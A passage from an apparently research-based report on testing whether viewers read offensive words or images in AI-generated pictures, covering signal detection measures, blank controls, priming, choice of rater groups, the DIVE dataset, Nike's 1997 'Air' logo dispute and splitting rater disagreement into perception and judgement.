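Personality explains little of this. Researchers usually report the link as a correlation, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Squaring it gives the share of the variation that the two measures have in common. Partos and colleagues found correlations of about 0.3 between false reports and a questionnaire on unusual experiences, such as odd perceptions and magical beliefs. Lhotka and colleagues found that people with more delusion-like ideas found more hidden figures in photographs (a correlation of 0.36), but not more letters or faces in noise. Lhotka and colleagues also cite a study of more than 1,000 people that found a correlation of 0.14 between false reports and hallucination-like experiences, or about 2% of the variation. The small studies may well have overestimated the link.

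Hartmann and Müller (2023), in *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise*, showed 278 students ten pictures of visual noise, six of which contained no object. Students who rated the empty pictures as more likely to contain an object tended to believe more in COVID-19 conspiracy theories (0.21) and in the paranormal (0.14). Ratings of the four pictures that contained an object showed no such link.

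The results for vivid mental imagery conflict. Salge and colleagues found that people who pictured things vividly reported more faces, but the evidence was weaker when the instructions were less suggestive, and there was no link in fine-grained white noise. Partos and colleagues found no link at all. In *Flowers in the Attic* (2020), Cropper, McCauley and colleagues hid faces and flowers in noise. Readiness to say yes was associated with one personality trait in their first experiment and a different one in their second. The evidence from illness is more consistent. *Face pareidolia in male schizophrenia*, which reviews this literature, reports that people with Parkinson's disease or dementia with Lewy bodies see illusory faces and bodies more often.

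So an evaluator can't use a personality questionnaire to find the viewers who see words or figures that aren't there, and would do better to measure the tendency directly with blank controls, which are test images known to contain no word or figure. The evaluator can then count how often each viewer reports one anyway.

### Separating sight from readiness to say yes

Suppose that two groups look at the same signs and one reports twice as many swear words. Its members may be better at making out letters, or they may need less evidence before they say yes. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates the two by looking at the blank controls as well as the signs. A yes to an image that has the target is a hit, and a yes to a blank control is a false alarm. The rates are

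H = hits ÷ number of images with the target,

F = false alarms ÷ number of blank controls.

The theory assumes that each look at an image gives the viewer some amount of evidence for the word, and that the amount varies at random from one look to the next. Plotted on a graph, the evidence from blank controls forms a bell curve. The evidence from images with the target forms another of the same width, further to the right. The viewer says yes whenever the evidence passes a certain point. Two numbers then describe the viewer:

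d′ = z(H) − z(F),

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. At a d′ of 0, viewers say yes to blanks as often as to targets. Students in Rieth and colleagues' study averaged 2.9 with clear letters, and those in Partos and colleagues' study averaged 1.2 with faint faces. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the viewer needs before saying yes. It is 0 when the cut-off is halfway between the two peaks, and higher when the viewer is more reluctant to say yes.

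A smeared sign is hard to fit into this scheme because nobody can say whether the swear word is "really" there. An evaluator can still treat the smeared signs as the targets and count every report of the word on them as a hit. d′ then measures how much more strongly the marks suggest the word than a blank does, but it doesn't show that the people who reported the word were right.

An evaluator could show two groups of viewers a batch of signs with worse smears than the SHIRTS sign and warn only one group to look out for offensive words. All the figures in this example are invented.

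| Group | Report the swear word on smeared signs | Report it on blank controls | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 40% | 10% | −0.253 | −1.282 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Warned | 62% | 24% | 0.305 | −0.706 | 1.01 | 0.20 |

The warning raises reports of a swear word by more than half on the smeared signs and more than doubles them on the blank ones. The warned viewers are no better at telling a smeared sign from a blank one, and nearly all of the change is in their criterion for reporting a swear word. An evaluator who had tested only the warned group would miss this and conclude that most people read a swear word in the smeared signs.

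Another method treats the false alarms as guesses and removes them. If a share p of viewers truly see the word and the rest guess yes at the blank-control rate, then H = p + (1 − p) × F, which gives p = (H − F) ÷ (1 − F). That comes to 33% for the unwarned group and 50% for the warned one, so by this method the warning did make more people see the word. The two methods disagree because the guessing formula assumes that a blank never gives anyone the impression of a word, which is hard to believe after the experiments with linen and noise. The figures alone can't show which method fits better, so an evaluator who wants to know should also ask viewers how sure they are.

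Warned viewers who have the same d′ as unwarned viewers but a lower criterion aren't necessarily making up what they report. They may be reporting fainter impressions, or the warning may change what they see. The difference may not matter much for predicting complaints, because someone who sees a swear word after a warning will object to it like anyone else.

Real warnings may affect more than the criterion. When Partos and colleagues told students to expect faces in 75% of the images, both the criterion and d′ fell compared with the 50% group, d′ by about 0.26. Expecting 25% raised d′ by about 0.21. So a warning could make viewers worse at telling whether something is there, as well as readier to say yes.

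A small test cannot show that sensitivity (d′) is unchanged. If each group gave 100 independent answers to smeared signs and 100 to blanks, the 95% margin of error on the difference in d′ would be about ±0.56. Reducing it to ±0.1 would take roughly 3,000 answers of each kind per group. A test of ordinary size can detect a large shift in the criterion, but it will usually miss a modest change in sensitivity.

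### The test, step by step

The order of the questions matters because a viewer can't forget a suggestion. Everyone should describe all the images before anyone sees a list of readings, and should finish choosing readings before the first question about harm. Asking all the questions about one image at a time would bias the answers about every image after the first.

1. Hide the prompt and the suspected word. Remove captions, file names, the complaint and other people's answers, and give the test a dull title. The person running it shouldn't know which images are blanks. Viewers do need to know before they agree to take part that they may see offensive material, which is itself a hint. The best compromise is probably a general notice at sign-up, identical for everyone, that doesn't mention words. At the end, ask viewers what they think the test was about. If many say "hidden swear words",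 and especially if they had guessed early on, the hiding has failed.

2. Fix the size and the viewing time. A smear that looks like an R on a phone may fall apart on a large monitor, and longer viewing gives people more time to find things. Salge and colleagues worried that viewing distance had affected their first experiments and used a chin rest in the later ones. An online evaluator can't do that, but can set the image width, block zooming and show the whole picture for, say, five seconds. A close-up with unlimited time is a fair test too, as long as it has its own group and its own result. Something is wrong if phone users and desktop users give very different answers, or if many viewers say the image vanished before they had looked at the sign.

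3. Ask for a free description. "What does the sign say?" already implies that it says something. A better request is: "Describe this picture in a sentence or two. If you notice any writing, type it as you see it. It's fine if you don't." Göbel and colleagues point out that an instruction to search for a particular thing biases people towards seeing it, and that open instructions reduce this. Their own request to draw everything shows that an open instruction can still encourage people to produce a lot. If most viewers type a word for the blanks, the wording is pushing them. If hardly anyone mentions the lettering on any sign, clear ones included, the question is too vague.

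4. Offer a choice of readings. Some viewers will have noticed a swear word and been too polite to type it. Partos and colleagues mention the possibility that anxious participants held back strange answers for fear of seeming odd. Show each image again with the candidate readings in random order, including several harmless words, "no word", "more than one of these" and "something else". For a red patch that might be blood, the candidates can come from an earlier group's free descriptions. Keep these answers apart from the descriptions, because the list itself is a suggestion. The sign of trouble is a swear word that hardly anyone typed but many people now choose, for the blanks as well as the smeared signs.

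5. Mix in blank controls throughout. They should come from the same generator and have the same colours, blur and setting as the smeared signs. Partos and colleagues found that coarse, blurry noise drew more false reports than fine-grained noise, so a clean white sign would be too easy. Add some clear signs to check that people are paying attention, and some smeared signs whose intended word is known and harmless, to show whether any smear at all will bring out the swear word. If nobody ever reports anything on a blank, the blanks are probably too obvious. If people report the swear word on them as often as on the smeared signs, the marks have little to do with it.

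6. Ask about harm last. A question about offence tells people that there is something to be offended by, and they may look again until they find it. Remind viewers of the reading they gave and ask about that, without letting them change it. If people who reported no word still call the image harmful, either the question has made them suspicious or they object to something else in the picture. One more open question, "What in the picture makes you say so?", should show which.

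The share of blanks, or noise-only images, seems to matter less than one might expect. Cropper and colleagues raised it from half to three-quarters, and the number of false alarms stayed the same. *Overly Strong Priors for Socially Meaningful Visual Signals*, which links illusory faces to psychosis-proneness in healthy people, used 60 noise images out of 100. Both tests had faces or flowers as targets, so the result may not hold for words, but making about half the items blank is a reasonable place to start.

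One easy mistake in the analysis is to exclude viewers who report very little. Rieth and colleagues had a good reason to do so, since they needed reports to analyse, but it raised the false-alarm rate for faces in one experiment from 32% to 39%. In a test of a smeared sign, viewers who see no word in any image are part of the result. Another easy mistake is to apply the formula for d′ to a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. Such rates will often occur with free descriptions, because an unwarned viewer may never type a particular swear word for a blank. A common remedy is to add half a report to each count and one to each number of images before dividing.

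Reading a swear word on one smeared sign may also make a viewer readier to find it on the next. Each viewer should therefore see the images in a different random order, and the evaluator should compare answers from the first and second halves of the session. If viewers report the swear word much more often in the second half, the safest answers to use are those each viewer gave for the first smeared sign they saw.

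### Viewers who have already read the complaint

A test that removes every hint measures an unprompted first look that many real viewers never have. Outside the laboratory, people often see an image with a caption or an angry comment attached, or because a friend has sent it and asked "Can you believe this?" If the image spreads because of the complaint, the warned group's 62% may be closer to the rate among real viewers than the unwarned group's 40%.

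The evaluator can solve this by running a second, primed group and reporting its results separately. They assign viewers to the two groups at random and show both the same images under the same conditions, except that the primed group first reads the real caption or complaint. It reads the original wording because a researcher's paraphrase may be milder or stronger. This group needs blank controls even more than the other, because without them nobody can tell how much of the 62% would have come from reading the complaint and then looking at any smudge.

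Pooling the groups would give 51%, a figure that describes neither kind of viewer and depends on how many people the evaluator put in each group. A weighted average makes sense only if the evaluator knows what share of viewers read the complaint before seeing the image. If one in ten do, the expected share who report the swear word is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 62%, or about 42%. If the complaint goes viral and nine in ten read it first, the expected share for the same image rises to about 60%.

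## Choosing whose reading counts

The share of viewers who read an insult in a smeared sign depends on who the viewers are. If the smear resembles an insult in Arabic, a panel that reads only English will miss it, however carefully the evaluator has designed the test. The evaluator can recruit from the general public, the people likely to see the output, the group the insult would target, or trained specialists, and that choice can determine the result.

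### The case for and against each group

Randomly sampling the public gives everyone's reading equal weight and prevents anyone from picking viewers to suit a preferred answer. Legal tests based on how an ordinary reader would take a text have a similar appeal. But a random sample works badly for meanings that few people recognise. If one person in a hundred knows a certain slur, a panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. Even in a perfectly representative sample, at most 1% would see the slur. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, note that most raters may overlook coded language that members of the targeted minority recognise.

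Testing a picture on its likely audience avoids counting people who will never see it. For the Firefly collage, that audience would be the readers of an article on real-estate business practices. But the company has to predict who the audience will be, and it may prefer a convenient prediction. Pictures also spread beyond their intended audience, and a complaint brings new viewers. If the audience shares the prejudice behind a slur, few of its members will object and the output will look harmless.

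The people a word insults are the most likely to know that it is insulting, and they bear most of the harm. The Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) relied partly on this argument. The Board reviews moderation decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook. The case concerned a Polish political party's post that used the word "murzyn" for a Black man. Meta had considered the word in 2023 and left it off its list of slurs, on the grounds that its use was historically neutral and that its resemblance to other words could lead to wrongful removals. A majority of the Board ruled that it was a slur and found it "especially compelling" that the group it refers to regards it as derogatory and harmful. The majority also cited dictionaries and the Polish Language Council. A minority accepted that the word may be offensive but wanted clearer evidence that it met Meta's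 definition of a slur.

However, a group rarely has a single view. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters to judge 100 social media posts containing a slur against their own group. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 depending on the slur, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Only six to nine people judged the posts for each slur, and they came from networks for people who work in AI, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the wider group might agree even less, since these raters had similar careers. Some of their disagreement was about whether a writer was reclaiming the slur as a mark of solidarity. That question may matter less for an image generator, which belongs to no group.

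Members of a targeted group may report seeing a slur from fewer strokes than other people need, so evaluators should show them blank control images, as they would other viewers.

Trained specialists can learn slurs that most people never come across and apply one policy consistently. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, defended their role in its comment on the Polish ruling, arguing that Meta already had regional teams to decide what counts as a slur and that the Board had made an ad hoc addition to their list. But when specialists misjudge a word, the mistake affects every post that contains it. In January 2024 Meta listed "tugeges", which Meta (2025) translated as an insult to the intelligence of Kenya's Kikuyu people. A detection tool then removed a user's comment containing the word, and a moderator upheld the removal. Meta took the word off the list in July 2025, after questions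 from the Oversight Board. If the Board's majority was right about the Polish word, Meta's specialists had also made a mistake in leaving that word off the list.

### How groups rate generated images

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, a dataset that provides the largest direct comparison of how different groups judge generated images. The researchers took 1,000 images and their prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures. The prompts include "beautiful secretary", "Tall Japanese lady" and "people being taken by a tornado". The researchers classified 450 of the pairs as bias, 300 as sexually explicit and 250 as violence. They favoured pairs that earlier raters had disagreed on, so the set contains a larger share of disputed images than a generator would normally produce.

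The 637 raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. They fell into 30 groups defined by two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories, with roughly 20 raters in each group. One group, for example, was Black women aged 18 to 27. Each person judged about 50 pairs, which gave 31,980 sets of answers after the researchers excluded careless raters. The table shows average scores, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely), for how harmful raters found an image themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it.

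| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 28–43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

The gap between Black and White raters is the widest, but their scores overlap heavily. The probability that a Black rater's score was higher than a White rater's was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.55 for women against men and 0.503 for the youngest raters against the oldest. All of these differences were statistically significant, but with so many ratings, even small differences can be.

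Combining the categories revealed more than age alone. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement inside each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a result above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Raters aged 18 to 27 scored 1.04 as a whole, but Black raters of that age scored 1.38, the highest of any group defined by age and race. Members of that group still disagreed with one another on many images, with agreement of only 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

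Small differences in average scores can change decisions about particular images. The researchers simulated an ordinary evaluation by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from the other raters. In a set of 450 bias images chosen for being contentious, the Black, South Asian and Latinx groups would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 images (about 6%) that the other raters would have passed.

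The comparison with specialists is harder to interpret. An earlier analysis of the same ratings, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), gave a figure of 25% for images that most trained raters had called safe but the diverse raters judged unsafe. The gap was largest for bias. But the selection of images made such a result more likely, because the original submitters had called 366 of the 1,000 images unsafe and all five trained raters had called them safe. Nobody recorded the trained raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so the effect of their training can't be separated from that of their backgrounds.

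Rastogi and colleagues conclude that demographics are "a crucial proxy for diverse viewpoints" about generated images. That is fair for group averages, but demographics are a poor guide to how an individual will judge an image. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026), a reanalysis of the DIVE data involving two of the original researchers, found that age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for 8.9% of the variation in how harshly different raters scored. Two people who match on all three will therefore differ in harshness, on average, almost as much as two people picked at random. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, warns against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's judgement from a group's average.

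A strong group effect can account for only a small share of the variation in labels. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black raters as for White raters. Yet differences between the tweets explained 92% of the variation in the labels, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Demographics are a good reason to recruit widely, but evaluators can't use them to predict the answers of people who were never asked.

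Saakyan and colleagues also estimated what a panel would miss without raters from a particular cultural background. They used the World Values Survey to sort raters' countries into four broad types, according to how traditional or secular a country is and whether its people put more weight on survival or self-expression. Of the 887 DIVE images with enough ratings, 123 (13.9%) were probably unsafe according to exactly one type. This count is generous because any score above 0 made a rating "unsafe" and three ratings per type were enough. Two "unsafe" ratings out of three therefore made it 69% likely that most people of that type would object. When the researchers required stronger evidence across all their datasets, the overall share fell from about 10% to about 3%.

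None of this shows whether the groups saw different things. DIVE asked raters how harmful an image was and why, but never what it showed. The closest option let raters who were unsure about the harm say that they couldn't make sense of the image. Only the optional written comments might explain a score of 0. In the formula from the start of this report, DIVE measures something like the total, but neither of the two chances that produce it.

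The raters had also read the prompt before they uncovered the image, which could have suggested what to see and what to object to. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the prompt's effect from the picture's. DIVE therefore supports asking several groups whether a smeared sign is harmful, but it gives no reason to expect Black and White viewers to read the letters differently. Differences in language are a much better reason to expect different readings.

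### The same letters in different languages and dialects

People learn which words are rude. For *Taboo language across the globe* (Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues, 2024), 18 laboratories in 17 countries asked 1,046 native speakers of 13 languages to write down every taboo word they could think of. New participants then saw sets of six words, drawn from a mix of the more common answers and ordinary words, and picked the most and least offensive word in each set. Others picked the most and least taboo words in the same way. Each word appeared in 30 different sets.

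People in different countries find many of the same subjects taboo. A vulgar word for the female genitals, or a phrase containing one, was among the ten most frequent answers in every sample. Most of the 20 words rated most taboo or offensive were sexual words or slurs. But sexual words dominated in the East Asian, Slavic and Spanish-speaking samples, while slurs were more prominent in English-speaking and central European countries. The targets of the slurs also reflected local history, and included Mexican people in the United States, Pakistani people in Britain and Arab people in Belgium. Blasphemies reached the top 20 only in Italy.

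Each language spells a shared taboo differently, so people who hold the taboo may not recognise it in another language. The Italian blasphemies would be meaningless to most people in Thailand, including those offended by blasphemy in Thai. A viewer's language therefore limits which offensive readings of a generated image are possible, and upbringing affects how much each one matters.

Speakers of the same language can differ too. In *Social acquisition context matters*, Sendek, Herzmann and colleagues (2021) tested whether Americans react to British taboo words as they do to their own. They first had 62 people in North America and 63 in England rate the words. The table gives the average ratings for the 30 American and 30 British words they later used.

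| Words and question | American raters | British raters |
|---|---|---|
| American words: how offensive to people in general (1–9) | 5.91 | 4.87 |
| British words: how offensive to people in general (1–9) | 4.20 | 4.40 |
| American words: how well understood (1–5) | 4.51 | 4.52 |
| British words: how well understood (1–5) | 3.65 | 4.50 |

The researchers then recorded the brain activity of 23 American students, who had little contact with British speakers, while the students decided whether strings of letters were real English words. The students accepted 91% of the American taboo words but only 76% of the British ones. The American taboo words also produced the strongest brain response 0.5 to 0.7 seconds after they appeared, a response that psychologists associate with emotion. The British taboo words produced no stronger a response than neutral words, even though the analysis included only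 words the students had recognised.

Sendek and colleagues attribute the difference to how people learn taboo words. Someone who was scolded for a word as a child reacts to it differently from someone who only knows that it is rude abroad. The Americans' weaker understanding of the British words may also have contributed, although the researchers think this is unlikely. The study measured brain responses to words in 23 students, which is weak evidence about who would complain about an image.

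An American panel may be a poor substitute for a British one, even if the two give similar answers to a questionnaire about people in general. Americans and Britons gave the British words almost the same score for offensiveness, but the Americans understood the words less well. The students failed to recognise about a quarter of them in clean type, and would probably have missed more if the letters had been smeared.

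### Nike's "Air" logo

In 1997 a dispute arose over a logo that Nike had put on a range of summer basketball shoes. The logo was the word "Air" in flame-like letters, which suited shoes with names such as Air Melt, Air Grill and Air B-Que, according to Deseret News' *Nike draws Muslim fire for flamelike shoe logo*. Some people who knew the Arabic script thought the logo looked like "Allah", the Arabic word for God, a reading that most customers could not have had.

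Nike (1997) described the events in a press release. In late September 1996, a Muslim distributor in the Middle East noticed that the logo on salesmen's samples resembled "Allah" and suggested ways to fix it. Nike dropped the design and separated the "A" from the "ir". In March 1997 the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), an advocacy group, reported that samples with the first design had turned up in the Muslim community. On 27 March CAIR said that people could still read the revised logo as "Allah", and demanded an apology, an investigation, staff training and a recall.

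Nike and CAIR announced a settlement on 24 June. Nike apologised, stopped making shoes with either version of the logo, and said it had diverted more than 30,000 pairs from Saudi Arabia, Lebanon, Kuwait, Malaysia, Indonesia and Turkey. News reports put the recall itself at 38,000 pairs. A Nike spokesman said in Business Standard's *Recalls 38,000 Pairs That Offend Muslims* that these were in the company's distribution centres worldwide, and that Nike would obliterate the logo before selling them. CAIR accepted that Nike had not meant to offend.

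A random sample of American shoe buyers would almost certainly have cleared the logo, because few of them could read Arabic. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people who read Arabic script see "Allah" in the logo, and that everyone who sees it objects. If the logo and readers' reactions stay the same, the shoe will offend 0.6% of buyers in a market where 1% read the script and 57% in a market where 95% do.

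Nobody appears to have measured the real percentage. CAIR's director, Nihad Awad, called the logo "almost identical" to the Arabic word, but he was leading a campaign, and Muslims who had received CAIR's alerts already knew what to look for. The distributor is a better witness because he or she raised the problem before any public complaint and while working for Nike's commercial benefit, though one person's reading can't show how common that reading was.

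The same distributor's advice also shows the danger of relying on one member of a group. Nike changed the logo after the distributor made suggestions for a version that Muslims should find acceptable, but it still ended up in a dispute with CAIR. Either the distributor or CAIR may have judged most Muslims' reactions correctly. Nike could have learned more by showing the new logo to 50 people who read Arabic script, without telling them what the problem was.

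The complaint also depended on where the word appeared. "Allah" is not a slur, so a list of banned words would have been useless. Awad told Religion News Service (1997) that it was offensive to put God's name on a shoe, which gets dirty. CAIR did not ask Nike to recall caps and T-shirts with the same logo. Redrawing the letters could reduce how many people saw the word in the logo, and those who did see it objected less when it was on a cap than on a shoe.

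The case suggests asking different people different questions. People who can read the script are the right ones to ask how the marks read. Among them, members of the group concerned can best judge how offensive that reading is in context. The likely audience determines how many such people will see the marks. Specialists can suggest readings to test, and can check the answers against a policy. How much weight to give each group's answers in the final decision is a separate choice.

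### Recruiting the viewers

An evaluator should consider languages before demographics. The panel needs people who read the main languages used wherever the output will appear, and people who read any other script the marks resemble. Nike's logo, for example, was in English letters but needed Arabic readers. For a global service, a specialist in each major script could first check the images for resemblances, and the evaluator could recruit a full panel only where the specialist finds one. If the suspected word is regional, the panel also needs people who know the dialect.

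Ethnic categories are a poor substitute for checking what people can read. DIVE's "East Asian" group combined the recruitment website's East Asian and Middle Eastern categories, so an Arabic reader and a Japanese reader could have counted as the same kind of rater. A short reading test with clear words in the relevant script would identify the people who can read it. The words should be harmless so that they don't give away the suspected reading.

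Upbringing is harder to test. Saakyan and colleagues recommend asking where raters were born or have lived longest, because someone's current country may reflect a recent move. They trust nationality less, since people with two passports may report whichever one earns them more on a recruitment site. Sulpizio and colleagues had a native speaker living in each country run or help run the study there. One person translated the instructions, and another checked the translation by translating it back into English. An evaluator can easily copy both precautions.

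An evaluator needs fewer viewers to find out whether anyone in a group has a certain reading than to measure how common that reading is. The table assumes a random sample from the group.

| Viewers in the group | Chance of missing a reading that 10% of the group have | Margin of error on a result near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | about ±44 points |
| 20 | 12% | ±22 points |
| 30 | 4% | ±18 points |
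| 100 | under 0.01% | ±10 points |

Thirty viewers per language or group is a reasonable minimum for discovering readings, and about 100 for estimating a percentage on one disputed image. Some research suggests smaller numbers, but for different problems. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found little benefit beyond 20 raters per item when looking for patterns of disagreement across whole datasets, where hundreds of items make up for the small number of raters on each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports a minimum of 25 raters for one measure with 1,000 items, based on simulations comparing the performance of two AI models.

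Showing more images to the same few people does not solve this. Someone who is quick to see swear words will see them on sign after sign, so 20 viewers who each judge 50 signs do not provide 1,000 independent answers. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for one dataset rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis accounted for raters' habits.

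The evaluator should ask "What do you see?" and "How do you feel about it?" and never "How would Muslims see this?", which asks one viewer to speak for a whole group. DIVE's results support this wording. The differences between groups shrank when raters had to guess how harmful others would find an image, with the probability for Black against White raters falling from 0.57 to 0.53. Such guesses seem to hide some of the variation the evaluator is trying to find. The viewers within each group should also differ in age, region and, where relevant, religious practice. The evaluator should report how many gave each answer, because "Arabic readers saw the word" could describe 16 people out of 30 or all of them.

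Organisations such as CAIR can propose readings, explain why a setting makes a word worse and help find viewers, but an organisation's statement shouldn't count as one of the 30 answers or replace them.

Recruitment can also filter out the people most likely to object. DIVE accepted only raters who had opted in to studies with harmful content, which is ethically necessary but probably makes the panel harder to upset than the public. Chance and colleagues received 54 sign-ups and 21 completed sets of ratings. At that rate, an evaluator who needs 30 viewers from a group should sign up nearly 80 and publish the number who withdrew alongside the results.

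## Separating disagreement about what is seen from disagreement about harm

When half of a panel calls a picture harmful and the other half doesn't, they may have seen different things in it, or they may have seen the same thing and disagreed about how harmful it was. The DIVE scores can't be used to tell these cases apart, but some raters described what they saw in optional comments.

### Paint, blood and distorted faces

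In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed the 5,372 comments that DIVE's 637 raters left on its 1,000 prompt-image pairs. For the picture generated from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 raters gave violence as a reason for finding it harmful, and four said it was not harmful.

The raters had read the prompt first, so they knew that the red was meant to be paint. One still wrote that the picture showed a man covered in blood. Another wrote that the paint "could be construed as blood", and a third that people would take it for bloodstains without the explanation. The last two seem to have seen paint but worried that viewers who didn't know the prompt might see blood. A rater could tick violence for any of these reasons, so we can't tell from the 28 ticks how many people saw blood.

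Raters also found meaning in faults that an engineer would put down to poor image quality. One took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another called a different picture harmless because the man in it just had a slightly distorted face. Other raters reacted to the prompt. One wrote that the image wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is". Someone who thinks that could reasonably give the picture a high or low score.

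The comments can't show how common any of this is. Raters commented on only 16.8% of the pairs they judged, and a third of the raters never commented. Ninety raters, 14% of the total, left more than 20 comments each and wrote at least 35% of all the comments.

DIVE's two harm scores are also hard to interpret. Every group of raters expected other people to find the images more harmful than they did themselves, and the gap was wider for men than for women. Wang and colleagues tested whether pictures of women explained this difference, but it hardly changed when they left out the sexual and gender-related images.

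A rater who predicts other people's reactions has to guess both what they will see and whether they will mind. Someone who sees paint but expects others to see blood can answer 0 for themselves and 3 for others. Someone who sees blood, isn't bothered by it, and thinks other people are more squeamish can give the same answers. The gap between the two ratings therefore doesn't measure perceptual ambiguity, although a large gap on one picture would be a good reason to ask viewers what they see in it.

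### Splitting the variance

An evaluator who has collected readings, and then harm ratings from the same people, can calculate how much of the disagreement goes with differences in reading. Count each "harmful" as 1 and each "not harmful" as 0. If a share h of viewers say "harmful", the variance of their answers, a standard measure of how much they differ, is h(1 − h). It is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. This total always divides exactly into two parts:

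h(1 − h) = Σ q × r(1 − r) + Σ q × (r − h)²,

where both sums run over the readings. For each reading, q is the share of viewers who have it, and r is the share of those viewers who call the output harmful. The sum with r(1 − r) is the variance within readings, which comes from people who saw the same thing and judged it differently. The sum with (r − h)² is the variance between readings, which comes from differences in the objection rate from one reading to another.

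Suppose 50% of raters call each of three pictures harmful. The pictures and their numbers are invented.

| Picture | What raters see, and how many object | Variance within readings | Variance between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained shirt | Half see blood and all object; half see paint and none object | 0 | 0.25 |
| Dead deer | All see a dead deer and half object | 0.25 | 0 |
| Twisted face | Half see pain and 80% object; half see a bad drawing and 20% object | 0.16 | 0.09 |

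An evaluator who had asked only about harm would get 50% for every picture and couldn't tell them apart. Redrawing the stain so that it is plainly paint would end the argument over the shirt. The only change to the picture that would settle the argument over the deer is removing it. For the face, an evaluator would need to address both what people see and what they consider harmful. People who see pain in it are four times as likely to object as people who see a bad drawing, but the difference in reading accounts for only 36% of the variance (0.09 out of 0.25), because people with the same reading also often disagree about harm.

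The same calculation distinguishes the two versions of the SHIRTS sign that 12% of viewers find harmful. The total variance is about 0.106 for both. In the version where 20% of viewers read the swear word and 60% of those object, differences in reading account for 55% of the variance. In the version where 60% read the swear word and 20% of those object, they account for only 9%.

The evaluator should fix the list of readings before looking at the harm ratings, because the split depends on how finely the list divides them. Merging "blood" with "a red stain" moves variance from between readings to within them. If every viewer's description counted as a separate reading, all the variance would be between readings and the result would be meaningless. Small panels also exaggerate how much the reading matters. With 30 viewers, even if the reading has no effect on judgements of harm, an average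 of about 7% of the variance will fall between readings by chance when there are three readings, and about 17% when there are six.

### Mistakes, vague instructions and real differences of opinion

Some of the variance within readings comes from raters who were tired, misunderstood the question or would have answered differently the next day, rather than from differences in values. The usual agreement scores are little help in telling these sources apart. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) points out that a low score doesn't show whether the cause is error, subjectivity or incomplete guidelines.

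For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish five sources of labelling problems, each with its own remedies. The examples in the table apply their scheme to the SHIRTS sign.

| Source | Example | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater skims the picture and ignores the instruction to report any writing | Retrain the rater, give feedback or exclude them |
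| Ambiguity | The instructions don't say whether an incomplete swear word counts | Rewrite the instructions or change the answer options |
| Impossibility | The marks fit two words equally well | Process the image again or drop it |
| Subjectivity | Two raters read the swear word and only one minds it | Rewrite the instructions or change the answer options |
| Identity | A rater has an AI model fill in the answers | Exclude the rater |

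Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" only for unclear instructions, so perceptual ambiguity belongs under "impossibility" in their scheme. Their remedies suit someone building a dataset, who can drop a few items, but an evaluator ruling on a complaint can't drop the picture that caused it. Rewriting the instructions to reduce subjectivity also makes sense only if the evaluator wants everyone to apply one standard. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a more useful distinction for this purpose. It recommends fixing disagreement that comes from mistakes, and keeping and analysing disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences.

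Treating every disagreement as a mistake can be unfair as well as inaccurate. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting raters' work and refusing to pay for it, although unclear instructions or undecidable items were more likely causes. A rater who sees a swear word in a smear that most of the panel reads as SHIRTS could lose their pay for an honest answer.

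One way to detect careless or unsettled answers is to ask the same person again later. Researchers rarely do this; Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that reported it, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of research on language technology. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores had correlations of only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier ones. The two sets of new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68), so much of the original disagreement can't have been a settled difference of opinion.

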